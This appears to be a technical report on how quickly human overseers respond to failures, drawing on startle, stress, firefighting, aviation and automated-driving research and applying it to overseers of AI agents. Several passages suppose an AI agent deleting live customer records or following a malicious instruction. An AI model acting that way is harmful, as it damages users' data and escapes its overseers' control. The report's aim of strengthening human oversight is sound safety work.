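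Gillen tested 40 two-pilot crews from a US airline and trained every second crew beforehand. The test was either a loss of airspeed and altitude data at high altitude, followed by a fire bell, or an aborted landing with little fuel left. The trained crews flew significantly better. But their training also covered the right pitch, power and bank settings for unusual events, and they practised similar emergencies in the simulator. They may have done better because they knew how to fly the aircraft in that situation, rather than because they coped better with startle.

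This suggests that practising the specific failure helps overseers more than general advice about staying calm, because an overseer who has seen the failure before has less reframing to do. Assessors should still measure how overseers respond when the failure comes without warning, because Landman's pilots did worse when a stall they had practised minutes earlier took them by surprise.

### How much time to add

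The allowance depends on what the overseer sees and hears. The values below are judgements based on small experiments. They adjust response times from people who were expecting the event.

| Kind of event | Example | Time to add |
|---|---|---|
| Loud, but expected and familiar | A known alarm with a practised response | 0 to 1.5 s |
| Quiet and unexpected, but easy to recognise | A car drifts out of its lane | About 1 s |
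| Loud and unexpected, during a demanding task | A bang and a fire bell during a landing | About 3 s on average, and 10 s for slower people |
| Hard to reconcile with what the overseer believes | An AI agent deletes live data during a test | About 1 s, plus the time needed to find the right explanation |

The range for a familiar alarm reflects the length of the reflex. It starts at zero because Thackray and Touchstone's students responded to the loud noise without delay. Where the task needs precise movements, the assessor should also expect poor control for about two seconds and control slightly worse than normal for up to ten.

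The one-second allowance for a simple surprise matches the average interruption that Rivera and colleagues cite, and is close to the difference between the braking times Markkula quotes for expected and surprising events. An assessor who starts from a figure that already includes surprise, such as Markkula's 1.5 seconds, should not add the allowance again.

In the earlier example of a car that stops steering in a bend, the driver has only about 1.1 seconds to respond. Allowing one second for startle and surprise raises the average response time from 0.7 to 1.7 seconds, which is too late.

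The values for a loud and unexpected event come from Martin and colleagues' 18 pilots, and are the least certain in the table. They also leave out people who never take the right action. Two of the pilots (11%) landed when they should have climbed away, though with so small a sample the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 35%. Adding seconds cannot account for such cases, so an assessor has to count them as failures of oversight.

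When an event contradicts what the overseer believes, the time they need to find the right explanation has no standard value, so the assessor has to measure it using the failure in question.

A failing software system may surprise its overseer without startling them. An AI agent that deletes the wrong files makes no noise, so the overseer's hands and eyes work normally and the assessor can leave out the allowance for the startle reflex. The overseer may still need a long time to realise what the agent is doing. A message such as "deleting live customer records" would probably shorten that time more than a loud alarm would, because it gives the overseer the right explanation immediately.

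## Allowing for acute stress

A startled person's movements recover within seconds, but the stress of facing a serious failure can last as long as the failure does. Acute stress is the response of mind and body to a single recent threat. It can impair a person's ability to keep several facts in mind or change a plan, and an overseer may have to do both in an emergency. Experiments show modest average effects, which can't be converted into a standard number of seconds of delay. In many cases, an assessor should therefore allow for more wrong decisions instead of slower ones.

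### The fast and slow stress responses

The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes two pathways that start when a person perceives a threat. In the fast one, known as the "fight-or-flight" response, nerves signal the adrenal glands to release adrenaline and noradrenaline almost at once. Heart rate and blood pressure rise, and more blood flows to the large muscles. The slow pathway relies on hormones that travel in the blood and ends with the release of cortisol, which helps the body mobilise energy.

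The Psychologist puts the start of cortisol release at about 20 to 30 minutes, but measurements suggest this is closer to the peak. Dickerson and Kemeny (2004) combined 208 laboratory studies covering 6,153 participants and found that cortisol was highest 21 to 40 minutes after a stressful task began. Geissler and Domes detected a rise from 14 minutes after the stress.

| Time since the person recognised the threat | What happens in the body | What the overseer may be doing |
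|---|---|---|
| First few seconds | Adrenaline and noradrenaline rise, and the heart speeds up | Steering a car back into its lane |
| Up to about 10 minutes | The fast response continues while the threat lasts | Handling an aircraft emergency, or working out what an AI agent is doing and stopping it |
| About 15 minutes | Cortisol is rising | Searching for the cause of a slow failure in a plant |
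| 21 to 40 minutes | Cortisol peaks | Containing the damage, or deciding whether to restart |

Stress from a failure begins only once the overseer has recognised a threat, so it cannot delay them in noticing that failure. It can affect how they understand the problem, choose an action and carry it out, and whether they notice a second failure. When a car stops steering in a bend, the emergency is over within a few seconds. That is too soon for cortisol to play a part, and even the fast stress response has little time to build up, so the allowances for startle and surprise are enough.

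### How stress can weaken thinking

The prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead, keeps information in mind, directs attention and holds back unsuitable actions. Arnsten (2009), in *Stress signalling pathways that impair prefrontal cortex structure and function*, explains how stress can weaken it:

1. The amygdala responds to a threat by activating cells in the brainstem, which release noradrenaline and dopamine into the prefrontal cortex. These two chemicals and adrenaline belong to a group called catecholamines.
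2. At moderate levels, the chemicals help. Noradrenaline acts on its most sensitive receptors and strengthens the signals between neurons that keep a piece of information in mind. Dopamine suppresses irrelevant signals.
3. At high levels, noradrenaline also acts on less sensitive receptors, and dopamine overstimulates its own. The connections weaken and the neurons fire less.
4. The amygdala and the circuits behind habits grow stronger at the same time, so fast, automatic reactions take over from deliberate thought.

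Too little of either chemical also impairs the prefrontal cortex, so performance follows an upside-down U as the level rises.

Much of the evidence comes from animals. Researchers recorded from neurons that kept firing while monkeys remembered, for several seconds, where a light had appeared. A drug that mimics high noradrenaline levels reduced this firing. Drugs that block the less sensitive receptors prevented stress from impairing the animals' memory. There is also some evidence from people, in whom a drug that blocks another noradrenaline receptor prevented stress from reducing flexibility.

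The effect depends on control over the stressor. *Loss of Prefrontal Cortical Higher Cognition with Uncontrollable Stress* (Datta and Arnsten, 2019) reports that a stressor an animal can control does not trigger dopamine release in the prefrontal cortex. Arnsten adds that in early human studies, people who felt in control often performed normally, even if the control was an illusion. An overseer who has used the stop button successfully may therefore think more clearly in an emergency than one who doubts that it works.

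### What experiments on people show

The most common way to cause stress in a laboratory is the Trier Social Stress Test. In the version that *Stress Effects on Mood, HPA Axis, and Autonomic Response* describes, volunteers prepare for ten minutes, give a five-minute speech and do five minutes of mental arithmetic, all in front of a panel that appears to be judging them.

*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) combined 51 studies of executive functions, the abilities people use to plan and to control their thoughts and actions. The studies used this and other stressors and included 2,486 people in total.

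| Ability | What an overseer might use it for | Effect of stress (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory: keeping information in mind and updating it | Remembering which steps are complete | −0.20 overall, −0.30 when there is a lot to remember |
| Cognitive flexibility: switching between rules or ways of thinking | Dropping a wrong explanation | −0.30 |
| Cognitive inhibition: ignoring distractions | Ignoring irrelevant alarms | −0.21 |
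| Response inhibition: holding back a habitual action | Not braking when braking is wrong | +0.30 |

The figure g is the difference, in standard deviations, between the average scores of stressed and unstressed people. At g = −0.30, about 62% of unstressed people would do better than the average stressed person. The result for flexibility comes from only six studies, and the true effect could be from almost nothing to about −0.58.

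A small average effect can still matter when a safety claim allows very few errors. Suppose 1% of calm overseers perform badly enough to choose the wrong action. If performance follows a bell curve, a drop of 0.30 standard deviations raises that share to about 2%. Shields and colleagues estimate that the effect on flexibility reaches −0.54 in the most carefully controlled studies, and a drop of that size would raise the share to nearly 4%. This is only an illustration, because scores on a memory or card-sorting test may not translate directly into decisions about a failing system.

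Only response inhibition seemed to improve, and that result is fragile. The lower end of its range is close to zero, and Dang (2017) argues in a commentary that Shields and colleagues put several tests in the wrong category. In *Response* (2017), Shields defended the categories as based on earlier research. An assessor should not assume that stress will help an overseer resist the wrong habit.

Newer experiments have had mixed results. In *Acute Stress Impacts Executive‐Social Function*, Guo, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested 86 male students before and after a group version of the Trier test or a harmless substitute. Only the unstressed students got better with practice at remembering a sequence of digits. Stress had no significant effect on holding back responses, ignoring conflicting words or switching between rules. Prefrontal activity tended to rise in the stressed group and fall in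 the other, which we would not expect from Arnsten's account. The stressed students may have been working harder to keep up.

The timing of stress's effect on working memory is also uncertain. Geißler, Friehs and Domes reviewed earlier experiments and proposed that working memory dips in the first ten minutes because of noradrenaline, and again from about 25 minutes because of cortisol. But when Geissler and Domes tested people repeatedly after a stressful task, their working memory did not get worse.

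### Narrowed attention and freezing

Stress also shifts people's attention from what is most relevant to what is loudest, brightest or moving, according to Arnsten. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) lists "attentional tunneling" among the effects of a strong startle. A pilot in this state might stare at one flashing warning and miss the falling airspeed beside it.

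The results for cognitive inhibition suggest that this narrowing does not generally help people ignore distractions. Many researchers had expected it to help, because stress would focus attention on the threat. Narrowing probably helps when the failure is the most conspicuous thing in view and does harm when something else is more conspicuous. A plant operator surrounded by alarms may therefore take longer to find the important one under stress, even though each alarm is easy to see.

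Diarra and colleagues use "freezing" for both a halt in movement after a startle and a break in the current task after a surprise. For the halt in movement, they cite a 1993 experiment on rats by Plappert and colleagues. The break in the task resembles the pause of about one second that Rivera and colleagues reported.

It would be far more serious if an overseer did nothing until the point of no return had passed. The findings on rats and one-second pauses don't show how often that happens, so an assessor has to look for it in realistic trials.

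### Why the Yerkes–Dodson curve gives no usable number

Many textbooks and training courses plot performance against stress or arousal as an upside-down U, with the best results at a medium level. They call this the Yerkes–Dodson law, after an experiment that the psychologists Robert Yerkes and John Dodson published in 1908.

Yerkes and Dodson trained mice to enter a white box instead of a black one by giving them an electric shock when they chose wrongly. They varied the strength of the shock and how easily the mice could tell the boxes apart, and counted how many attempts the mice needed to learn the task. When the boxes looked very different, stronger shocks led to faster learning. When they looked more alike, a medium shock worked best, and the best strength fell as the boxes became harder to tell apart.

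The experiment measured how fast mice learn, so it gives no direct evidence about how well a trained person responds in an emergency. There is also no way to convert the strength of a shock into the stress of watching a reactor overheat. Because the best level of stress changes with the difficulty of the task, a researcher can fit almost any result to the curve afterwards by saying that stressed people who did well were below the peak and those who did badly were above it. Arnsten's upside-down U has better evidence, but it describes brain chemicals that nobody can measure in an overseer at work.

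### When stress helps

Arnsten notes that in many early experiments, stress worsened performance on tasks that needed complex, flexible thinking but sometimes improved it on simple or well-rehearsed ones. An overseer who has practised pressing a single emergency stop may therefore do it just as fast under stress, or faster.

Stress can even improve performance on some tasks that need thought. In *Effect of acute stress on working memory in pilots*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2024) gave 21 young pilots a version of the Trier test, in which a psychologist and a uniformed flight instructor scored their answers and sometimes frowned. Another 21 pilots did an easy version without judges. Afterwards, the stressed pilots were correct 95% of the time when judging whether a digit matched the one before it, compared with 92% for the other group. The groups did not clearly differ on the easier and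 harder versions of the task, or in response times. *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching* also reports a short-lived improvement, in an ability that the combined studies found was worse under stress.

The pilots also varied widely in how strongly they reacted. During the stressful test, their heart rates averaged 98 beats a minute with a standard deviation of 16, so roughly one pilot in six would have been below 82 and one in six above 114. An average is therefore little help in predicting how a particular overseer will react.

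A fast, automatic response helps only if it is the right one. Diarra and colleagues cite the pilot of Colgan Air Flight 3407, who instinctively pulled back on the controls when the aircraft approached a stall, although recovery requires pushing them forward.

### Stress without bodily danger

Someone who oversees software from a desk is in no physical danger, but can still be under severe stress. Dickerson and Kemeny compared how much cortisol rose during different kinds of task. When people were judged and could not succeed however hard they tried, it rose by 0.92 standard deviations. When only one of these conditions applied, it rose by about a third of a standard deviation. When people worked on a problem under neither condition, it did not rise. Judges in the room had a stronger effect than a video camera.

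An employee faces both conditions if they cannot stop an AI agent from deleting customer records and managers are watching and asking questions. Keeping managers away from the person at the controls might therefore help.

But a rise in cortisol does not show that someone will decide badly. Shields and colleagues found that working memory did not suffer more in studies where cortisol rose more. The Trier test also puts only a person's own reputation at stake, so it cannot show whether responsibility for other people's safety or money would be more or less stressful.

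The Trier test differs from a control room in other ways:

- The stress comes from a speech, and the memory test that follows has nothing to do with it. In a control room, the problem that causes the stress is also the one to solve, so concentrating on it may be useful.
- The measurements often come late. Liang and colleagues' pilots began the memory test at least five minutes after the stressful part had ended, and their heart rates during it averaged 85. Such results say little about the first minute of an emergency.
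- Volunteers know they can leave. Arnsten points out that this gives them some control, which probably makes the stress milder.
- Shields and colleagues left out experiments in which people did two tasks at once, although overseers often have to.

The first difference suggests that the laboratory results exaggerate the harm, but the last two suggest that they understate it. The Trier test can show that social pressure alone affects the body and sometimes thinking, but we cannot use it to estimate the error rate in a control room.

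### Adding time or expecting more mistakes

An assessor can allow for stress by assuming that the overseer either takes longer or chooses the wrong action more often. The right choice depends mainly on whether the overseer can discover and correct a mistake.

Adding time makes sense when overseers can correct their mistakes. An operator who closes the wrong valve may see that the pressure is still rising and try another, so the mistake only causes a delay. Adding time also makes sense if the overseer has to reread a checklist or ask a colleague before acting, or if the system has to wait for approval. The amount to add should be based on trials of the whole task under pressure, including the time people spend correcting errors.

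If there is no second chance, the assessor should assume a worse decision. This applies when the failure leaves only seconds to act, when the action is irreversible, or when the overseer has to work out something new while remembering a lot of information. In the simulator study by Paula and colleagues, for example, drivers had to press the accelerator to cancel false braking, and most did not. Adding a second to their assumed response time would not have predicted that.

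Without better data, it is reasonable to assume that stress at least doubles the share of wrong decisions, in line with the earlier calculation. If overseers respond in time on 99% of occasions but choose the wrong action on 2% of those, they prevent the harm on about 97% of all occasions.

A single, well-practised action needs no separate allowance for stress, but the assessor should not assume that stress will speed it up. For example, an employee whose only instruction is to press "stop" when an AI agent touches live data needs only the allowance for surprise. If they must also judge whether stopping halfway through a payment run would do more harm than letting it finish, the assessor should expect more wrong decisions.

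Some measurements already include the effects of stress. The pilots in Martin and colleagues' simulator study heard a fire bell and a bang close to the ground, so their delays and errors probably reflect stress as well as startle. An assessor who uses those figures should add a further allowance only if the real emergency would be much more stressful than the simulator.

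## Estimating how long it takes to decide what to do

An overseer who has noticed a failure and recovered from the surprise still has to choose an action. This may take seconds if they have handled many similar failures. If they have never seen anything like it, they may take hours or never work out what to do. An assessor therefore needs to know how familiar the failure will be to the overseer before estimating how long this stage will take.

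### How experienced people decide quickly

Naturalistic decision-making is the study of how experienced people make decisions on the job, often with little time, incomplete information and high stakes. It became a separate field in 1989, a year after a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. Its best-known model comes from interviews with fire officers.

In standard theories of the time, a person lists the options, scores each one against several criteria and picks the best. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, suspected that fire commanders have no time for this, and expected them to compare just two options. They interviewed 26 officers, who had an average of 23 years of experience, about 32 difficult incidents and identified 156 points in those incidents at which the officer could have acted differently.

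At 127 of those points (81%), the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what usually works in it. Officers compared options at fewer than 12% of the points, and rarely felt that they had made a decision at all. The researchers call this recognition-primed decision-making. It works roughly as follows:

1. The commander takes in the situation, including visible signs such as the colour of the smoke, the likely causes and the goals.
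2. They recognise it as a typical case of something they know.
3. This brings to mind what should happen next and which action usually works.
4. If there is time, they imagine carrying out that action to see whether it would work here.
5. They then carry it out, adapt it, or reject it and consider the next most typical action.
6. If events do not go as expected, they reconsider what kind of situation they are in.

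One officer had to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging from a sign support on a highway overpass. He rejected a standard harness because it fastens from the front and she was face down. A standard strap had the same problem, and he could not think of a simple way to adapt it. He settled on a firefighter's ladder belt, which fastens from behind. He made the decision in less than a minute. But the belt was too big, and she slipped through it, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realised only afterwards that he should have used a rope. Choosing the first option that looks workable is quick, but that option may not be the best one.

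### How far to rely on the interviews

The officers made 78% of the decisions in under a minute, and many of those in under 30 seconds. These times are rough because some officers were recalling incidents from more than five years earlier, and the researchers recorded answers such as "immediately" as less than a minute. The researchers did not formally check whether two people would classify the same decision in the same way. They studied how officers decided but did not assess whether the decisions were right, and some officers had made errors of judgement. Klein and colleagues treat the interviews as a source of hypotheses rather than firm evidence for the model.

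The times also leave out how long the officers took to understand the situation, which Klein and colleagues regard as the most important part of many decisions. An assessor who allows a minute for the whole stage therefore assumes that the overseer already understands the failure.

Decisions took longer at one fire in the study, where the commanders lacked that understanding. An oil tank had ruptured and caught fire at a pumping station, and none of the six small-town fire companies that responded had experience of anything similar. Their chiefs spent two days trying to work out what to do, then took a third day off just to plan. One said that "our heads were like stone". Consultants who knew such fires saw immediately what to do. Nine of the 22 decisions at this fire took more than five minutes, while none of the 134 decisions at the other incidents took that long.

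### When a quick decision deserves trust

A fast decision is useful only if it is usually right. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his research on errors in judgement, worked with Gary Klein to find out when experts' intuition is reliable. They had expected to disagree, but Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, settled on two conditions:

- **Regular cues.** The situation must offer signs that reliably indicate what is happening or what will happen next. A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses. Long-term political events give no such warning, and experts predict them no better than well-read amateurs.
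- **Practice with feedback.** The person must have had enough practice to learn those signs, with quick and clear feedback on whether they were right.

In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus since the 1990s that people can develop expertise in decision-making, but only under certain conditions. Confidence is not a reliable sign that those conditions were met, because people feel sure of wrong intuitions as well as right ones.

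Someone can also be an expert in one part of a job and not in another. Kahneman and Klein give the example of auditors, who may judge unpaid invoices well but miss signs of fraud. An assessor can therefore infer little from someone's years of experience unless they included the kind of decision in question.

People can even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. An early twentieth-century doctor often suspected that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and examined the patient's tongue to check. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them himself, and each new case seemed to confirm his suspicions.

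### Whether overseers of AI systems meet the conditions

An overseer of an AI agent probably meets the first condition for some failures. Deleting files outside its assigned folder is a clear sign that an agent is failing, whichever model it runs on. Other failures look like normal work. An agent that copies customer records to a new location may be making a backup, following a malicious instruction or misunderstanding the task, and the commands on the screen could be the same in each case.

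The second condition is harder to meet because serious failures are rare and vary in form. A new version of the model may also fail in ways the old one did not. Suppose a system fails seriously four times a year, and its developer replaces the model every six months. An overseer would then see about two serious failures of each version, and the two may not resemble each other. Some lessons will carry over between versions, but the overseer cannot know in advance which ones.

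Overseers also often get poor feedback on their decisions. A fire commander who aims water at the right place should see the smoke turn white within 30 to 60 seconds. An overseer who stops an agent may never learn whether it was about to do harm. If they let it continue, they may not discover any damage for weeks.

Simulated failures can give overseers practice and feedback, but only on the kinds of failure that the trainers have thought of. An assessor should not assume that an overseer will recognise a failure unless the overseer has practised with similar ones. For example, an experienced database administrator may see at once that a table is damaged but not know whether the agent will damage other tables or how to stop it safely.

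### US Airways Flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 with 155 people on board flew into a flock of geese soon after taking off from LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all thrust at about 2,800 feet (850 m). The captain landed on the Hudson River, and everyone survived.

| Time after the bird strike | What the captain did |
|---|---|
| 10 s | Started the auxiliary power unit, a backup source of electricity |
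| 12 s | Took over the controls |
| 22 s | Reported that he was turning back to LaGuardia |
| About 1 min | Turned down a runway at LaGuardia and mentioned the river |
| About 1 min 35 s | Asked about an airport in New Jersey |
| About 2 min 15 s | Rejected that airport and chose the river |
| 3 min 32 s | Landed on the river |

The crew had about 212 seconds between the bird strike and the landing, close to the often-quoted 208, but they had far less time in which to turn back and still reach a runway. Accident investigators later had pilots repeat the flight in a simulator. When the pilots turned towards an airport immediately, they landed successfully in 8 of 15 attempts. The one attempt to return to LaGuardia after a 35-second delay failed. The investigators added the delay to allow for the time a real crew would need to recognise the problem and decide what to do.

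A single attempt is weak evidence, and the pilots who turned immediately knew exactly what was coming. However, researchers who calculated possible flight paths similarly found that the aircraft could reach LaGuardia only if the approach began within about 16 seconds of the bird strike. The captain had taken over the controls four seconds before that limit.

The point of no return therefore depends on the action as well as the failure. The crew lost the chance to reach a runway before they could reasonably have understood their situation, but two minutes later they could still choose to land on the river. An assessor should work out the time available separately for each action that would prevent the harm.

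The captain seems to have considered the options one at a time, much as the fire commanders did, although the cockpit recording captures only what he said. He also acted without a full diagnosis. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that were too damaged to recover, because nothing in the cockpit showed how bad the damage was. The captain only had to know that the aircraft had almost no thrust and roughly how far it could glide.

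### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night with 228 people on board. The captain was resting, and two copilots were in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The false readings lasted about a minute at most. The aircraft would probably have been safe if the copilots had kept its nose angle and engine thrust roughly as they were.

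Instead, one copilot pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The copilot at the controls mostly kept the nose up instead of lowering it to recover. The captain returned after about a minute and a half and did not identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

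Investigators thought it was probably already too late to save the aircraft when the captain came back. By that estimate, the crew had about a minute and a half to save it, so an assessor who counted every second until impact would greatly overstate the time available.

Several things made the failure hard to understand. The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but the display showed no message about it. The copilot may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast, since he reduced thrust and said he had that impression. Surprise and stress probably made it harder for him to drop a wrong explanation.

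The stall warning also gave the copilot feedback that made the wrong action look right, as happened to the doctor with the typhoid patients. The warning switched off when the measured speed fell below 60 knots (111 km/h), because the system then treated its readings of the wing's angle to the air as invalid. When the copilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by pulling the nose up again, and the warning stopped.

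### Too little time or too little understanding

An overseer can fail because time runs out before they can act, or because they do not understand what is happening. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether more time would have helped. The crew of Flight 1549 might have reached a runway with another half a minute before the point of no return. The crew of Flight 447 were still confused after more than four minutes, so a little more time would probably not have saved them.

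The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An earlier alarm or a quicker way to stop the system helps an overseer who knows what to do but runs out of time. A confused overseer needs a display that explains the failure, practice with similar failures, or an action that is safe to take without diagnosing what went wrong.

In a trial, an assessor can let the simulated failure continue past the point of no return to distinguish overseers who needed more time from those who could not work out what to do. If most of those who miss the deadline find the right action a few seconds later, they needed more time. If they still have not found it after ten minutes, no realistic amount of extra time would be enough, and the assessor counts those cases as failures of oversight.

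### Default actions in place of diagnosis

If diagnosis takes too long, an organisation can tell overseers to act before they know the cause. Pilots, for example, learn memory items, the first steps of an emergency procedure, which they carry out from memory. For an AI agent, the rule might be to stop it first and diagnose the problem afterwards. The overseer then only has to recognise that something is wrong, not work out why.

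A case from the fire study supports this approach. An officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was unusually hot and quiet. He had no idea why, but he ordered everyone out. The main fire was in the basement, and the floor collapsed within a minute of his order. He was experienced enough to sense that something did not fit, and leaving was a safe response to almost any explanation.

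A default action still depends on the overseer recognising when to use it. Air France had an emergency procedure for unreliable airspeed, with steps to memorise, but neither copilot called for it. Investigators found that other crews who lost their speed readings at cruising altitude had not used the emergency steps either. Pilots were supposed to use them if the failure dangerously affected the safety of the flight, a judgement that a confused crew may be unable to make.

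The trigger for a default action should be something the overseer can see directly. "Stop the agent if it opens a live database" is easier to follow than "stop the agent if it behaves dangerously". Klein and colleagues make a similar point about firefighting, where a rule to withdraw crews from danger is useless to someone who cannot recognise the danger.

The drill also has to suit the situation. The crew of Flight 1549 used a checklist that Airbus had written for engine failures above 20,000 feet, where pilots have much more time. They completed only about a third of its three pages and never reached the part about landing on water. They also never reached the step for starting the auxiliary power unit, but the captain had already started it without waiting for the checklist, which kept the electricity on and preserved the automatic protection against a stall. His experience made up for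 an unsuitable procedure, but an overseer who lacks that experience has only the procedure to rely on.

### When stopping is dangerous

Whether "stop first" is a good rule depends on what a stop costs. Suppose the overseer believes there is a probability p that the system is failing, that the failure would cause harm H, and that a stop would prevent all of it at a cost C. Stopping is then worthwhile on average if

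p × H > C

If a failure would cost £1 million and an unnecessary stop costs £1,000, the overseer should stop the system whenever they think the chance of a failure is above 0.1%. They can reach that level of suspicion without diagnosing the problem. Most of their stops may turn out to be unnecessary, so the rule will work only if managers accept this and don't punish overseers for it.

If a stop costs £500,000, the overseer needs to be more than 50% sure, and the time for diagnosis comes back into the estimate. Stopping can be this costly, or worse, when the system is doing something that has to continue:

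- An aircraft cannot stop in the air.
- A car that brakes to a halt in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash.
- An agent that controls the cooling of a chemical plant may leave it to overheat if it shuts down.
- An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave some records in the old system and some in the new one, with neither usable.

In such cases, the default should be an action that keeps the situation stable while people investigate. For the crew of Flight 447, that action was to hold a known nose angle and thrust. A plant could switch to a simple backup controller, and an AI agent moving data could finish the current batch and not start another.

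Engineers have to design and test these actions in advance, because an overseer cannot invent them during a failure. The time needed should also include how long the system takes to reach the stable state. If a batch takes four minutes to finish, an overseer who presses the button ten seconds after the first sign of failure does not stop the harm until more than four minutes after that sign.

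## Using measured take-over times from automated driving

Researchers can also time several stages of an interruption together, from the first signal to the person's first action. They have done this most often with drivers of automated cars. On average, drivers act just under three seconds after the car signals them to take over or a hazard appears. An assessor can use that figure only after checking what the researchers timed, how much time the drivers had to respond and whether the drivers knew what would happen.

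### What take-over time includes

Most of the experiments simulate cars with Level 3, or conditional, automation. Unlike a Level 2 driver, a Level 3 driver may stop watching the road to read or watch a film, but must take over when the car signals. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) notes that the two levels can differ more in who is responsible than in the technology.

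Take-over time runs from the car's request, or from a critical event on the road, to the driver's first control action. According to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), some researchers stop timing when the driver's hands return to the wheel, while others wait for a deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. An assessor should check which definition a study uses, because resting a hand on the wheel does not change the car's path.

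Take-over time is usually shorter than the time needed, because it leaves out any delay before the car asks the driver to take over and the time the car takes to respond to the driver. It is also measured the same way whether the driver's action is right or wrong.

### The review of 129 studies

The most thorough analysis of take-over times, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Many studies tested several conditions, so together they supplied 520 average take-over times. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures the variation among these averages, which is smaller than the variation among individual drivers.

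Comparisons between two conditions within the same study give the best evidence about causes. In the table below, "time budget" means the time between the signal and the moment when the car would hit something or reach the limit of what its automation can handle.

| Comparison | Change in average take-over time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s | 6 or more |
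| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s | 6 or more |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert | +1.19 s | 5 or fewer |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s | 5 or fewer |
| Reading or watching something hands-free | +0.29 s | 6 or more |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s | 5 or fewer |
| A request instead of no request | −0.58 s | 6 or more |
| Second take-over instead of the first | −1.00 s | 6 or more |
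| Sound or vibration instead of a visual request alone | −1.41 s | 5 or fewer |

Occupied hands delay drivers much more than occupied eyes do. In a separate experiment, Zhang's team found that moving the arms back to the controls took longer than perceiving and understanding the request. Listening to something or doing a mental task had no clear effect on take-over time. Age had no consistent effect either, although older people react more slowly in simple tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may be more cautious and take over quickly even when they do not have to.

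Drivers took over much faster when the situation was urgent. They took an average of 3.95 seconds when there was no foreseeable danger, and 2.25 seconds when they had eight seconds or less before a collision or had instructions to react as fast as possible.

Comparing average take-over times from different studies can be misleading. When researchers tested drivers both with and without a take-over request in the same study, drivers responded faster with a request. Yet studies without a request had a shorter average (2.40 seconds) than studies with one (2.75 seconds). The studies without requests more often involved Level 2 cars, whose drivers are supposed to be watching the road already.

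Zhang and colleagues also found that the spread of take-over times grows with the average (a correlation of 0.82). In one study, people who had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24 seconds. In another, drivers given a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds. A condition that slows the average driver therefore usually delays the slowest drivers even more, so an assessor should not add the same fixed margin to every average.

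### What later reviews add

Three later reviews support the finding that drivers respond more slowly when they have more time. Soares and colleagues reviewed 36 simulator studies, and Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles. Sekadakis and Yannis combined 51 studies in a meta-analysis and found that take-over time rises by about 1.8% for each extra second of time budget, according to a summary by NRSO, the road-safety observatory of the National Technical University of Athens. The three reviews draw partly on the same experiments, so they are not independent.

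Studies agree less about the effect of traffic. Zhang and colleagues found slower responses when other vehicles were around, while Sekadakis and Yannis found faster ones in heavy traffic and suggest this was because drivers were more alert. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, the average take-over time for young drivers with no other task rose from 2.58 seconds in light traffic to 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Traffic may make drivers more alert while also giving them more to check before they act. An assessor should therefore measure take-over times in the traffic conditions in question rather than rely on a general correction.

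### Why drivers take longer when they have more time

Zhang and colleagues also describe Eriksson and Stanton's earlier review of 25 studies, which gave average take-over times for the most common time budgets. Liang and colleagues report a 2024 experiment by Wu and colleagues that tested longer time budgets.

| Time budget | Average in Eriksson and Stanton's review | Average in Wu and colleagues' experiment |
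|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 2.07 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | Not tested |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | Not tested |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 2.98 s |
| 11 s | Not tested | 3.47 s |
| 15 s | Not tested | 3.08 s |

The main explanation is that drivers do not always respond as fast as they can. If there is no hurry, they may check the mirrors or adjust their seat first. The drivers with the 60-second countdown could surely have grabbed the wheel in less than 20 seconds, but had no reason to.

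The way researchers calculate averages may also contribute. A driver with a three-second budget cannot record a take-over time of four seconds, because the car will already have crashed or reached its limit. Zhang and colleagues point out that the averages are too low because they leave out drivers who did not respond at all. This probably lowers the averages most for short budgets, because more drivers run out of time.

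An observed take-over time is therefore not the minimum a driver could achieve. Drivers who take six seconds when they have 20 might still succeed if they had only five. But drivers who respond quickly in an urgent test may respond more slowly when the situation looks harmless. It is safest to test people with the same time budget that the actual failure would give them.

### From the first action to stable control

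Drivers often touch the controls before they understand what is happening around the car. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers travelling at 120 km/h had seven seconds to take over. They first braked or steered after 2.89 seconds on average, but were still poorly aware of the situation.

Drivers take longer to regain stable control than to make a first input. Liang and colleagues describe a 2021 study that compared different times between the driver's first input and the automation reaching its limit. Drivers needed at least four seconds to keep collisions below the level the researchers had set. Liang and colleagues also compared ten studies that recommended a time budget and found that the recommendations left drivers an average of six seconds after taking over.

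| What the driver has regained | Approximate time after the request | Basis |
|---|---|---|
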